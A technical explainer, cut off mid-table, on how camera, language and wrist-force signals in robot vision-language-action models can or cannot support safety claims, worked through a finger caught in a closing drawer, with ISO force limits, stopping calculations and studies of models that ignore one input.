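# Combining vision, language and force signals into safety evidence for robots

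## The three signals, the robot and the assurance case

Many robots that work near people now act on three kinds of input together: camera images, instructions in ordinary language, and measurements of the forces the robot exerts on things. Engineers call each kind of input a modality. Before such a robot goes to work, its makers have to argue that it is safe enough, and much of their evidence comes from recordings of these inputs. Using three modalities instead of one only sometimes makes the argument better.

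Suppose a robot arm that shares a workbench with a worker has to close a drawer. The gripper pushes on the drawer front, and the drawer slides in until it meets resistance about two centimetres short of closed. The worker has a finger in the gap between the drawer front and the frame, and the gripper blocks the camera's view of it. A colleague across the bench notices that the drawer has stopped and says "it sticks, push harder".

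At that moment the camera image shows a drawer front, a gripper and a narrow gap, with no finger visible. The force/torque sensor at the robot's wrist, which measures pushes along three axes and twists about them, records a push that rises quickly as the drawer slows. The language input is the original instruction, "close the drawer", and now the colleague's remark, which both gives a diagnosis and tells the robot what to do. Nothing in the three inputs contradicts the diagnosis. A drawer with a swollen wooden runner would have produced much the same picture, a similar rise in force and the same remark.

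### How the signals enter the robot

A camera delivers a grid of colour values, which is often coarse by the time it reaches the robot's controller. *ForceBench* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark for comparing ways of giving force readings to a robot, used one external camera and one at the wrist, each with images of 224 by 224 pixels. If such an image spans a metre of bench, a finger 15 millimetres wide covers three or four pixels.

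The force/torque sensor measures three forces and three torques at the wrist, some distance from the fingertip and even farther from whatever is behind the drawer front. In the benchmark, Han and colleagues did not subtract the weight of the robot's hand, so the readings are not zero even when the hand is touching nothing. Most robots also measure their own posture, such as joint angles and gripper opening, which roboticists call proprioception. Some models also use sound or depth, but according to *FD-VLA* (2026), these help less than force or touch in tasks with a lot of contact, because only force and touch sensors measure the physical interaction directly.

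Language has no sampling rate. It arrives when somebody types or speaks, and speech has to pass through a recognition program first.

The other two signals, vision and force, have quite different sampling rates. *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a force-aware robot controller tested on jobs such as wiping a vase and peeling a cucumber, recorded images 30 times a second and wrist forces 120 times a second. If the drawer closes at 10 centimetres a second, it travels about 3 millimetres between images and less than a millimetre between force readings.

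A fast sensor does not guarantee a fast reaction, however, so a statement that a robot "has force sensing at 120 hertz" does not establish how long the arm would go on pushing. The main model of He and colleagues makes a new plan only once a second, and a smaller program uses the measured force to correct the rest of the planned movement ten times a second. Between two plans the drawer could travel 10 centimetres. In the benchmark of Han and colleagues, the arm receives commands 15 times a second, but most of the models they tested issue 50 commands at once and take in no new image or force reading until the arm has carried them all out, more than three seconds later. Other designs are quicker. The controller in *Wrench-ACT* (2026), which uses three cameras and a force reading but no language, runs at about 50 cycles a second. *Master Micro Residual Correction with Adaptive Tactile Fusion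 and Force-Mixed Control* (2026) describes a robot with a main controller running at 10 cycles a second, a force-based corrector at 60, and beneath them a layer at 125 that lets the arm yield to contact.

### From signals to movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, describe three parts that nearly all such models share. A visual encoder turns the image into a list of numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction and the posture readings, and an action decoder turns the result into commands for the arm. In the survey's notation the whole model is a conditional probability, which in words reads:

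p(next action | images so far, posture readings so far, instruction)

In this formula, the images and posture readings have a time index, but the instruction is a fixed description of the task and has none. The formula therefore has no obvious place for the colleague's remark in the middle of the push, and somebody has to decide whether to replace the instruction with the remark, add the remark to it, or keep the remark out of the model's input.

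Training is mostly imitation. Engineers collect demonstrations, usually by steering the robot remotely by hand, and adjust the network until its commands resemble the demonstrated ones. Han and colleagues kept only successful demonstrations, 1,600 in total, and none of their eight tasks involves a person. A model trained on such data has examples of resistance from taps, knobs and drawers, but none from a person's finger.

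The standard formula does not include wrist force either, and designers have added it at several points. Han and colleagues compared six designs on one shared VLA. One design rounds the six force numbers and writes them into the text prompt, next to the instruction. Another passes them through a small network directly into the part that generates movements, and a third adds them just before the output. *VisForce* (2026) instead draws the force onto the wrist-camera image, at the fingertips, so that the same part of the network processes both the force reading and the picture.

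On average, force signals help these robots finish their tasks. The prompt design raised mean success from 23.25% to 35.31% in simulation and from 40% to 63% on a real robot. But the two designs that also used the last second of force history did worse than a model without force signals at screwing a nut onto a bolt. He et al. report a larger gain, from just under 49% for the better of two models without force signals to 85% for their full system, over 80 trials each. Some of that gain came from extra training on human corrections, without which their force-aware model reached 73.75%.

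All of these figures measure task completion. The closest match to the scene at the bench is a benchmark task in which the robot pulls a drawer open against rising resistance and must stop at a specified level. Pulling past the mechanism's limit counts as a failure. That rule is sensible for protecting the drawer, but a robot could score perfectly and still crush a finger with a force the mechanism easily tolerates.

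A conventional robot would do the same job with separate programs. A perception program finds that the drawer is 20 millimetres from closed and that no hand is near it, a planning program decides on a push of 20 millimetres, and a control program drives the motors. Each program passes the next a statement that an assessor can check. If the perception program misses hands behind the gripper, testing that program alone will reveal the fault. A VLA need not produce any such statement between receiving pixels and issuing commands, so if it misses a hand, its log may not contain a false "no hand is near" entry for an assessor to find.

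Roboticists accept this loss so that robots can handle a wider range of tasks. In *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the move to VLAs as an attempt to escape the brittleness of the older chains, which cope badly with objects and requests that nobody planned for. Engineers also combine the two approaches. In the benchmark, the VLA only outputs target positions for the hand, and an ordinary control program works out how the joints should move to reach them. Engineers can put a force limit in that program, where it applies to the motors however the VLA interprets "push harder".

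### Hazards, safety functions and the operating domain

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and gives the crushing hazard as an example. In the scene, the hazard is the closing gap, which exists every time the drawer closes, whether or not a finger is in it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the machinery law that applies from 20 January 2027, defines risk as the combination of how probable an injury is and how severe it would be.

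A safety function is a part of the control system meant to prevent a named harm. For the drawer, it could be a stop that triggers when the force at the wrist passes a set limit (how high that limit may be depends on the part of the body at risk). Under the regulation, the manufacturer must fix the limits of safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The colleague's "push harder" may therefore make the robot push harder only while the force stays below the limit, and may not change the limit itself. The manufacturer also cannot dismiss the remark as somebody else's mistake, because the law requires designers to plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and telling a stuck machine to push harder is easy to predict.

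When the stop activates, the robot should end in a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold without causing harm. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, applies the term only to things that can enter or remain in a safe state when something fails. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), written for electrical storage systems, counts a system as being in a safe state only if no conditions can occur that might lead to intolerable risk. An arm that has stopped moving while its motors still hold the drawer against the finger does not meet that definition, even though a report that the robot stopped would be true.

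The operating domain is the set of tasks, places, people and conditions that a safety claim covers. Robot standards define this domain for the whole job. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm, so the same arm with a heavier drawer is a new case. The standard also assumes that the workplace excludes or restricts the public and that the people near the robot are working adults, so a safety argument that relies on it does not carry over to a family kitchen.

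### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and reasoning that connects them. A small claim could be that if a finger is between this drawer and its frame, the arm stops pushing before the force on the finger exceeds the permitted limit.

The argument breaks this into claims that are easier to check. The wrist reading has to rise when something blocks the drawer, the stop has to trigger at its threshold, and the pushing force has to drop soon enough afterwards. To gather evidence, an engineer could put a dummy finger with its own force gauge into the gap, let the arm close the drawer on it 200 times at full working speed, and record both the wrist reading and the force on the dummy. If the force on the dummy stays under the limit every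 time, the claim has some support. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) points out that confidence in the conclusion depends on the reasoning step as well as on each premise, so 200 good recordings are not enough if the argument is missing a step.

Such a gap is easy to find here. Suppose the engineer tested with an empty drawer. When a moving drawer hits a finger, its own momentum presses on the finger too, and the wrist sensor is on the wrong side of the drawer to measure that part. Leaving friction aside, the force on the finger is

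F(finger) = F(push) + m × d

where m is the mass of the drawer and d is how sharply it slows down. An empty drawer of 2 kilograms that goes from 10 centimetres a second to rest in a hundredth of a second adds 20 newtons. With 6 kilograms of tools in it, the same drawer adds 80. A specific doubt of this kind, about a claim or about whether its evidence supports it, is what safety engineers call a defeater. The engineer can answer it by repeating the test with a full drawer, or by narrowing the operating domain to empty ones.

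The example also shows the difference between a signal, a test result and safety evidence, which people often confuse. A signal is a single reading, such as 31 newtons at the wrist at a given instant. A test result is a record of many readings taken under known conditions, such as the log of 200 closings. Safety evidence is a record that bears on a claim, and whether it does depends on the claim as much as on the record. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming assurance cases, argues that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its alternatives as well as support the claim. A log of 10,000 closings with nothing in the gap and no excessive force would be almost no evidence for the claim about the finger, though it looks far more impressive than 200 closings on a dummy finger. A robot with a broken stop function would have produced the same log, because the stop was never needed.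 The log may still be good evidence that the robot can close drawers.

Adding a sensor can weaken or strengthen a safety argument, depending on how the argument uses it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through part of a safety argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each one. They suggest that confidence might improve where several diverse arguments can each support the same claim. If the drawer is safe only when the camera, the speech recogniser and the force sensor all work, each of them is one more thing that can fail. A second camera with a clear view behind the gripper could add separate support, since it could reveal the finger even if the force limit were set too high.

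The camera already at the bench cannot help in this way while the gripper blocks its view. The colleague cannot see the finger either, so their report only repeats what can be inferred from the stalled drawer. On paper, the robot still has vision, language and force signals. Anyone judging its assurance case has to work out when adding a modality strengthens the argument that the finger is safe, and when it only appears to.

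## What vision, language and force can each show about danger

A signal strengthens the argument about the finger only if its readings would change when a finger is in the gap, and early enough for the arm to stop. At the drawer, vision, language and force each fall short of this test in a different way.

### What each signal can support

Camera images give evidence of where things are before anything touches. With a clear view, a perception program can locate the worker's hand when it is still a metre from the drawer, and no force sensor can give that warning. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, notes that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with other things uncertain. It adds that a robot reaching for an object may hide it from its own camera, as the gripper does here.

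An image without a finger in it supports the claim that the gap is empty if the camera has a clear view into the gap. If the gripper covers the gap, the image supports only the much weaker claim that no finger is visible. When a perception program outputs "no hand detected" in both cases, an assessor who reads the log later cannot tell them apart. Engineers can avoid this by having the program mark a hidden gap as unknown.

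Force readings support claims about the present, such as that contact has begun, that the arm is pushing with 31 newtons, or that the push has stayed under a limit for a whole test. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering jobs such as grinding and inserting pegs, describes force safety as an envelope over time, with limits on the size of the force, how quickly it changes and its total over an impact. Vision cannot show whether a robot stayed inside such an envelope. Before contact, the wrist sensor gives the same reading whether a worker's finger is a centimetre from the drawer front or the worker has left. It also measures the total force but not the area that carries it, so it records the same value for 50 newtons through a soft pad as through a hard edge.

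Language gives evidence of what people want, permit and believe. "Close the drawer" states a goal, and "go ahead, my hands are clear" gives permission and reports a fact. "Wait, my finger is in there" would be the most useful signal at the bench, because the worker knows about the finger before either sensor can register it. People can also set limits in advance. Zhang and colleagues give the example "do not exceed 5 N on cable", which engineers can translate into a constraint for a control program to enforce, but they warn that current models still misread limits on force and on no-touch regions.

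Spoken remarks like these are not measurements. The colleague's "it sticks" is a guess about the cause, and "push harder" contains no number. Silence is weak evidence of safety, because a worker who has not noticed the arm moving will not warn anybody. Speech is also slow, because the speaker has to notice the trouble, saying "stop" takes a few hundred milliseconds, and a recognition program then has to process the word.

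### Redundant and complementary signals

Two signals are redundant if either can reveal the same danger in time to prevent harm. They are complementary if they reveal different dangers, or the same danger at different moments, so that one cannot replace the other. To tell which, an engineer can imagine disconnecting one and ask whether the other would still be enough to prevent the injury.

Two cameras with clear views into the gap from opposite sides are redundant for detecting the finger, though how likely they are to fail together is a separate question. The colleague's remark and the camera image are not redundant, because neither can reveal this finger. It is harder to say whether the camera and the wrist sensor are. With the gripper out of the way, the camera could reveal the finger before contact, while the wrist sensor will respond after contact. Whether that response comes in time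 depends on how fast the drawer is closing, how quickly the force on the finger builds up and how long the arm takes to stop. Nobody can call the pair redundant until someone has quantified these factors.

### Keeping a distance

Robot engineers have two established ways of protecting people near a moving arm. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the two can touch. This requires continuously tracking the person's position with cameras or substitutes such as laser scanners and radar. In power and force limiting, engineers allow for contact but keep the force below what the affected body part can bear.

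Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, start from the classical rule for keeping a distance. It adds up everything that can shrink the space between person and robot before the robot has stopped:

d = u × (T + v/a) + v × T + v²/(2a) + C

Here d is the distance the robot needs if it moves towards the person at speed v, u is the person's own speed, T is the robot's reaction time, a is how sharply it brakes, and C is the distance that must remain once the robot has stopped. Parma and colleagues set u to 1.6 metres a second, T to 0.15 seconds, a to 2.5 metres per second squared and C to 25 centimetres. With these values, an arm may move at 25 centimetres a second when the person is 70 centimetres away, and it must be still when the person is 49 centimetres away. A worker at a shared bench will often be closer than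 that.

To reduce the standing still, Parma and colleagues built the distance rule into the program that moves the arm. The classical rule takes the person's speed as constant. Theirs also uses the person's measured acceleration, and 500 times a second it predicts the smallest distance that would occur if the robot went into a worst-case stop. Subtracting C from that distance gives a margin b, which is positive while there is room to spare. A control barrier function is a margin of this kind, which the controller must keep from falling below zero by obeying a rule:

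rate of change of b ≥ −γ × b

The constant γ sets how late the controller intervenes. At 9.65, the value in the preferred design, a 10-centimetre margin may shrink by almost a metre a second, a 1-centimetre margin by less than 10 centimetres a second, and a margin of zero not at all. The controller picks the accelerations that keep the arm closest to its planned movement while satisfying the rule.

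Two designs used this rule. One may swerve freely to get away from a person, and the other can also slow down along its path and has to stay within a set corridor around it. For comparison, a third controller applied the classical speed limit from outside. All three ran simulated pick-and-place work for 15,000 seconds against the same recordings of human movement:

| Controller | Laps finished | Waypoints reached | Mean share of planned speed |
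|---|---|---|---|
| Classical speed limit | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier rule, free to swerve | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Barrier rule, slows within a corridor | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

The corridor design also deviated from its path 63% less than the swerving one, on average. On a real UR10e, a common industrial arm, the deviation was about half as large. In that test, a stereo camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a sensor combining radar and camera checked the position.

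The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on productivity. In the real test, Parma and colleagues recorded moments when a person moved in quickly and the arm kept moving towards them after the margin had turned negative, because its motors could not reverse it at once. They suggest a larger C for such cases. They also conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but such a guarantee holds only while the person accelerates as predicted and the motors can deliver the braking the rule requires. The program also failed to find a solution in time in about one control cycle in 250,000, or once every eight minutes, and the arm then repeated its previous command.

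This design could protect the finger at the drawer without detecting it. Body-tracking points of this kind end at the wrist, so the 25 centimetres have to cover the length of the hand. If the camera shows the worker's wrist beside the drawer, the arm brakes or backs away, even though the gripper hides the finger. If the gripper or the worker's own body also hides the wrist, the rule has no position to use. The rule also has no force input, so it offers no protection once the drawer front is touching the finger.

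### Limiting the force

How much force a person can take depends on whether the body part can get away. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a hand or another body part, from transient contact, in which it only pushes the part aside. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a study with volunteers, describes the force in a transient impact as rising sharply and dropping again at once, while in a quasi-static pinch it builds up slowly, has no distinct peak and stays constant after the robot has stopped. A finger in a closing drawer can suffer both, first a blow from the moving mass and then a squeeze from the motors.

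The usual force limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits for the back of the hand as 280 newtons during the first half second of contact and 140 newtons after that. These limits mark the onset of pain, not injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the lower values to tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The specification then applies a scaling factor of two for brief contact.

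The specification turns a force limit into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μk)

F is the highest force permitted on the body part. The stiffness k states how much force it takes to compress that part by a given distance. The combined effective mass μ stands for the two colliding bodies, and v is the highest speed at which the robot may arrive. If m(R) is the effective mass of the robot and m(H) that of the body part, then

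μ = m(R) × m(H) / (m(R) + m(H))

The formula follows from an energy balance. When an arm hits a free hand, it pushes the hand along until both move at the same speed. By then, ½μv² of kinetic energy has gone into compressing the tissue, where v is their relative speed at contact and μ is their reduced mass. Tissue that behaves like a spring of stiffness k stores F²/(2k) under a force F, so setting the two energies equal gives the contact speed that produces that force. For hands and fingers, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. The specification takes the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts.

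The formula treats a UR10e, whose moving parts weigh about 30 kilograms, as a mass of 15 kilograms. With a hand of 0.6 kilograms and a limit of 140 newtons, it permits 0.67 metres a second. But a finger caught between a drawer and its frame cannot recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite. μ then becomes the full 15 kilograms, and the permitted speed falls to 0.13 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification because it changes the force limit for trapped body parts but not the masses. In a later article, *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (2026), they call the finite hand mass physically inconsistent for true clamping. For a lighter arm, they calculate that the permitted speed near hands drops to 26% of the value for free contact when clamping is possible, and to 14% if the engineer also uses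 the specification's rough estimate of the robot's mass. They consider so strict a limit unnecessary where a hand can move away, but a hand caught in a drawer gap cannot.

Measurements also show that the formula isn't enough on its own. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) made 934 measurements by driving a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa down onto a force gauge as stiff as a hand. The force varied by more than 100% depending on where in the arm's reach the impact happened, and the formula overestimated it in some places and underestimated it in others. The engineer with the dummy finger therefore has to test at the real drawer, with the arm in the posture it will use to close the drawer.

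The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 took over most of the specification but made only some of it binding. The annex on separation distances is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. The annexes on contact limits and how to test them are informative, meaning they are guidance. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits passed into the new edition unchanged, and the gripper manufacturer Robotiq likewise gives 140 newtons for hands and fingers. Because this limit is not binding, an assurance case that cites it must also include an argument that 140 newtons suits the contact in question.

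The ISO limits are probably too high for a drawer with a hard edge. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) limit the energy to 0.49 joules when a blunt surface traps a hand but only 0.02 joules when an edge does, because sharp shapes had damaged skin below the ISO limits in earlier experiments. At the hand's stiffness, 0.02 joules corresponds to about 55 newtons.

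### The finger in the drawer

With a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force on the finger reaches 140 newtons after 1.87 millimetres of compression. If the arm keeps the drawer moving at a steady speed v, the time from first touch to the limit is

t = F / (k × v)

A real finger is not a perfect spring, so the results show the order of magnitude and not the exact moment:

| Closing speed | Time to 55 N (hard edge) | Time to 140 N (sustained limit) | Time to 280 N (first half second) |
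|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm/s | 7 ms | 19 ms | 37 ms |
| 20 mm/s | 37 ms | 93 ms | 187 ms |
| 10 mm/s | 73 ms | 187 ms | 373 ms |

When the arm moves at 100 millimetres a second, a camera taking 30 images a second may not deliver a new image in 19 milliseconds. A force sensor running at 120 hertz delivers about two readings in that time, enough to register the contact. Stopping the arm in time is harder. The force-based stop that Thumm and colleagues used reacts within 100 milliseconds, Parma and colleagues assumed 150, and the safety setting on Svarny's UR10e allowed a stopping time of 300. Even with no delay, an arm that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared travels another 2 millimetres, which is more than the finger can withstand.

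The speed formula permits the same arm to arrive at 130 millimetres a second, in apparent conflict with this, because it counts only the energy of the moving mass and leaves out motors that keep pushing. The moving mass must also include the drawer. Adding 8 kilograms of drawer and tools to the arm's 15 kilograms lowers the permitted speed to about 107 millimetres a second. At 100 millimetres a second, the impact alone would bring the force on the finger to 131 newtons, even if the motors stopped pushing at the instant of contact. If the arm and drawer coast once the motors stop, the motors must stop within about 6 milliseconds of contact to keep the total force from passing 140 newtons.

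At 10 millimetres a second, the impact itself adds little force, and there is time to stop the arm. If the stop triggers when the force reaches 30 newtons above the drawer's ordinary friction, it triggers after 40 milliseconds. A reaction time of 100 milliseconds adds another 75 newtons, and the arm comes to rest with about 107 newtons on the finger. If the reaction takes 150 milliseconds, the force is about 144 newtons, just over the sustained limit. These margins also depend on which program stops the arm. Most of the models in Han and colleagues' benchmark would be too slow at either speed, because their force readings are three seconds apart.

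In experiments, reacting to contact has done little to reduce the force of the first impact. When Svarny and colleagues lowered the KUKA's limit on external joint torque from 30 newton metres to 10, peak forces fell by only about 5% on average. Thumm and colleagues consider stopping on contact useful mainly for limiting the squeeze that follows, and they designed their system to slow the arm before contact. It tracks the person's body and calculates every position the person and robot could reach before the robot has stopped. If they could touch, the system checks whether the robot could trap that part of the body against a fixed object or between its own links, and sets the energy limit accordingly.

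In simulations with recorded movements of six people, an arm that slowed down in advance covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered without any protection. An arm that had to avoid contact covered 59.2%. When the real arm hit a gauge that imitates different body parts, no force exceeded its limit, but the position of the body part was entered by hand. The tests therefore show that slowing down in advance works when the robot has the right position. They don't show whether a camera would have supplied that position, and in the drawer example it would not have.

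The robot can still slow down in time if it slows whenever the drawer is nearly closed, whether or not a finger has been detected. It can calculate the gap's width from its joint angles even when the camera's view is blocked. Engineers could cap the speed at 10 millimetres a second for the last 25 millimetres, which would then take two and a half seconds instead of a quarter of a second. A whole hand in the gap would need a longer slow stretch. With that cap and a fast enough stop, the wrist sensor can prevent harm from a blunt pinch by itself, and a camera with a clear view would be redundant with it. Without the cap, the two are only complementary, and when the gripper blocks the camera, the force signal arrives too late to replace it.

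This arrangement does not work with a hard edge. At 10 millimetres a second, the force on the finger reaches 55 newtons in 73 milliseconds, before an arm with a reaction time of 100 milliseconds has begun to brake. The engineer could lower the speed cap to about 3 millimetres a second, but the last 25 millimetres would then take about eight seconds. A soft strip along the edge of the drawer front, tested with the dummy finger, would probably be better.

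## Testing whether the robot's controller uses each signal

The wrist sensor can protect the finger only if its reading changes what the arm does. When a manufacturer writes that a robot "has force sensing", this may mean only that the wrist has a sensor, or that the sensor's six numbers reach the VLA together with the images and the instruction. Neither ensures that the drawer will stop, so a safety claim needs evidence that a different reading would have produced a different movement.

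*How Force Enters Matters* (Lee, 2026) describes a robot that pressed too hard even though its VLA received all six values from the wrist sensor. The robot's arm lowers a suction cup onto stacked cases of battery cells, which tolerate at most 15 newtons. All 100 of the VLA's training demonstrations showed the arm touching a case, stopping and moving back up. In all three attempts on the real robot, the VLA kept commanding the arm downwards after contact until a separate safety layer ended the run, at 15.4 to 18.7 newtons.

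Lee then changed how force enters the model. A fixed formula turns the readings into a few quantities, such as whether there is contact and how large the force is, which scale and shift the posture information before it enters the VLA. Trained on the same demonstrations, this version stopped by itself in all nine of its picks, at a median force of 2.5 newtons, although one pick reached 14.5.

The safety layer did respond to force, so an assurance case for the original robot could rely on that layer but not on the VLA. The case would also have to account for the overshoot. The stack's stiffness is about 5 newtons per millimetre, so an overshoot of 3.7 newtons corresponds to about 0.7 millimetres of extra travel. The same travel against a finger with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre would add about 55 newtons.

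### Why training can leave a signal unused

Imitation training rewards a network for reproducing the demonstrated movement, whichever input the network derives it from. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, a method for making VLAs follow instructions (the name has nothing to do with force sensors), explain the consequence with Bayes' rule:

p(action | image, instruction) = p(action | image) × p(instruction | action, image) / p(instruction | image)

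Suppose every demonstration that shows this drawer carries the instruction "close the drawer". The image alone then determines the instruction, both probabilities in the fraction equal 1, and the right-hand side reduces to p(action | image). A network that ignores language would fit this data perfectly. If half of the demonstrations instead opened the drawer from the same half-open position, the network would need the instruction to predict whether to open or close it, so training would favor using language.

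The controller can ignore force readings for the same reason. In successful demonstrations with an empty drawer, the push ends when the drawer is shut, which the joint angles already show. Lee tried to break such links by varying the stack height and the pressing force in the demonstrations, which ranged from 8 to 15 newtons. The original model still relied on a different cue to stop, the sensor that reports when the suction cup has sealed. In a simulation where the seal came early, it stopped with half a millimetre of excess travel. When the seal never came, it was still descending at the end of two of the six runs.

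Contact also makes up very little of the data. Lee's demonstrations average 194 time steps, and the first touch lasts one or two of them, so a network that gets only those steps wrong still has a low average error. The original and altered models all had errors of 0.84 to 0.96 millimetres per step on demonstrations kept out of training, so an engineer could not have told them apart from training results alone.

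Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who developed the force-aware robot controller *ForceFlow*, give another reason, which they call modal masking. During joint training, the much larger visual input dominates, and the network underuses the force signal. In their set-up, a pair of colour images contains 460,800 numbers, while the recent force history contains 60. To counter modal masking, they feed force and posture into every layer of the network, make its use of the images more selective, and train it to predict the next force reading along with the next movement.

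Adding a better input does not help if the network can keep using an old one. When Lee kept the raw wrist reading alongside the new force quantities, the model behaved like the original. The new quantities were correct and connected to the model, but setting them to other values changed its movement by 0.0 millimetres.

### When the image overrides the instruction

To find out how much language contributes, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the three parts of LIBERO where each scene goes with a single task, the model without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%, and in one of them it slightly outscored the model with instructions.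 In the fourth, LIBERO Goal, several tasks share one arrangement of objects, and the model without instructions scored only 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the model with them.

A third comparison used more varied recordings of real robots. The training error without instructions was 0.13, not far from the 0.08 with them. But the model without instructions succeeded in almost no trials in simulated scenes that looked different from the training data.

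These results show that many benchmarks can be passed without language. They don't show whether a VLA that does receive instructions follows them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this on three finished models. First they deleted the instruction and ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Then they built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that keeps the familiar scenes but asks for something else that is feasible there, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They recorded how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one instead:

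| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task done | New instruction: old task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 relies on language less than deleting its instruction suggests. Its success drops by about 76 percentage points without the instruction, but when given a new instruction, it does the old task almost five times as often as the new one. Some failures at the new tasks may come from missing skill, because the models had seen few or no demonstrations of them, but that does not explain why the robot carried out the old task. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene in part of the benchmark, average success at the new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%. So the models had some of the necessary skill, and the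 familiar object had been diverting them.

The same failure occurred on a real arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one.

One obvious remedy made matters worse. Deleting the instruction at random during training, a common technique for image generators, cut the rate at which π0.5 touched the right object from 39.3% to 9.5% in one part of the benchmark. What helped was to calculate the movement once with the instruction and once without it, and then to exaggerate the difference:

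a = a(without) + ω × (a(with) − a(without))

For π0.5, ω was 1.5. When a separately trained image-only model supplied the second movement, the robot touched the named object in 46.3% of trials, up from 30.8%, though it still did the old task in 36.2%. A drawback of this remedy at the bench is that it amplifies whatever the language input contains, including "push harder".

### When the instruction overrides the image

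A VLA can also respond to language and ignore what the camera shows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed, whether or not the task succeeded. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five models almost always went to where the requested object had been during training and closed the gripper on the object that was now there. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

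That result does not show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, so the researchers kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the location of the scene's usual task. π0, a variant of π0, and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so they were using the instruction to select a memorized location.

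Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly carried on with the old task. The two studies seem to disagree about this model, probably because they used different instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked for objects that each had their own location in training, while many requests in LIBERO-CF were rare or absent in training. The model may go to a familiar location when the request is familiar, and otherwise do the scene's usual task.

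Zhang and colleagues also examined attention in π0.5, the varying weights with which each part of the input draws on other parts. When they moved a wine bottle, the weights linking its name to the image shifted to its new position. The model had therefore located the bottle, but the arm still mostly went to the old position. The researchers then cut, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. One passes through the image, where the network matches the name to an object, and the other goes straight from the words to the movement. By a strict count, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Cutting the route through the image reduced this to zero, and cutting the direct route raised it to 64.

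In the original scenes, the model without the direct route still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. A test in familiar scenes would therefore have made this route seem unimportant, although it misdirected the arm whenever an object had moved. Zhang and colleagues used the finding to strengthen one route and suppress the other during operation, which raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% on a larger test.

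Both shortcuts would be dangerous when the robot closes the drawer. If the image of a half-open drawer is enough to start the closing movement, the robot may not stop when someone says "wait, my finger is in there". If the words "close the drawer" trigger a memorised movement, it may not stop even for a hand in plain view.

### When force makes a difference

The ForceFlow robot did six jobs with and without force input, 20 times each. The deviation in the table is the average gap between the robot's force and an expert's. It compares peak forces in the first four tasks and average forces during contact in the two wiping tasks:

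| Task | Success with force | Success without | Deviation with force | Deviation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping paper | 85% | 20% | 10.61 N | 30.03 N |
| Plugging into a socket | 90% | 75% | 3.58 N | 13.36 N |
| Pressing a dispenser | 90% | 0% | 5.03 N | 37.50 N |
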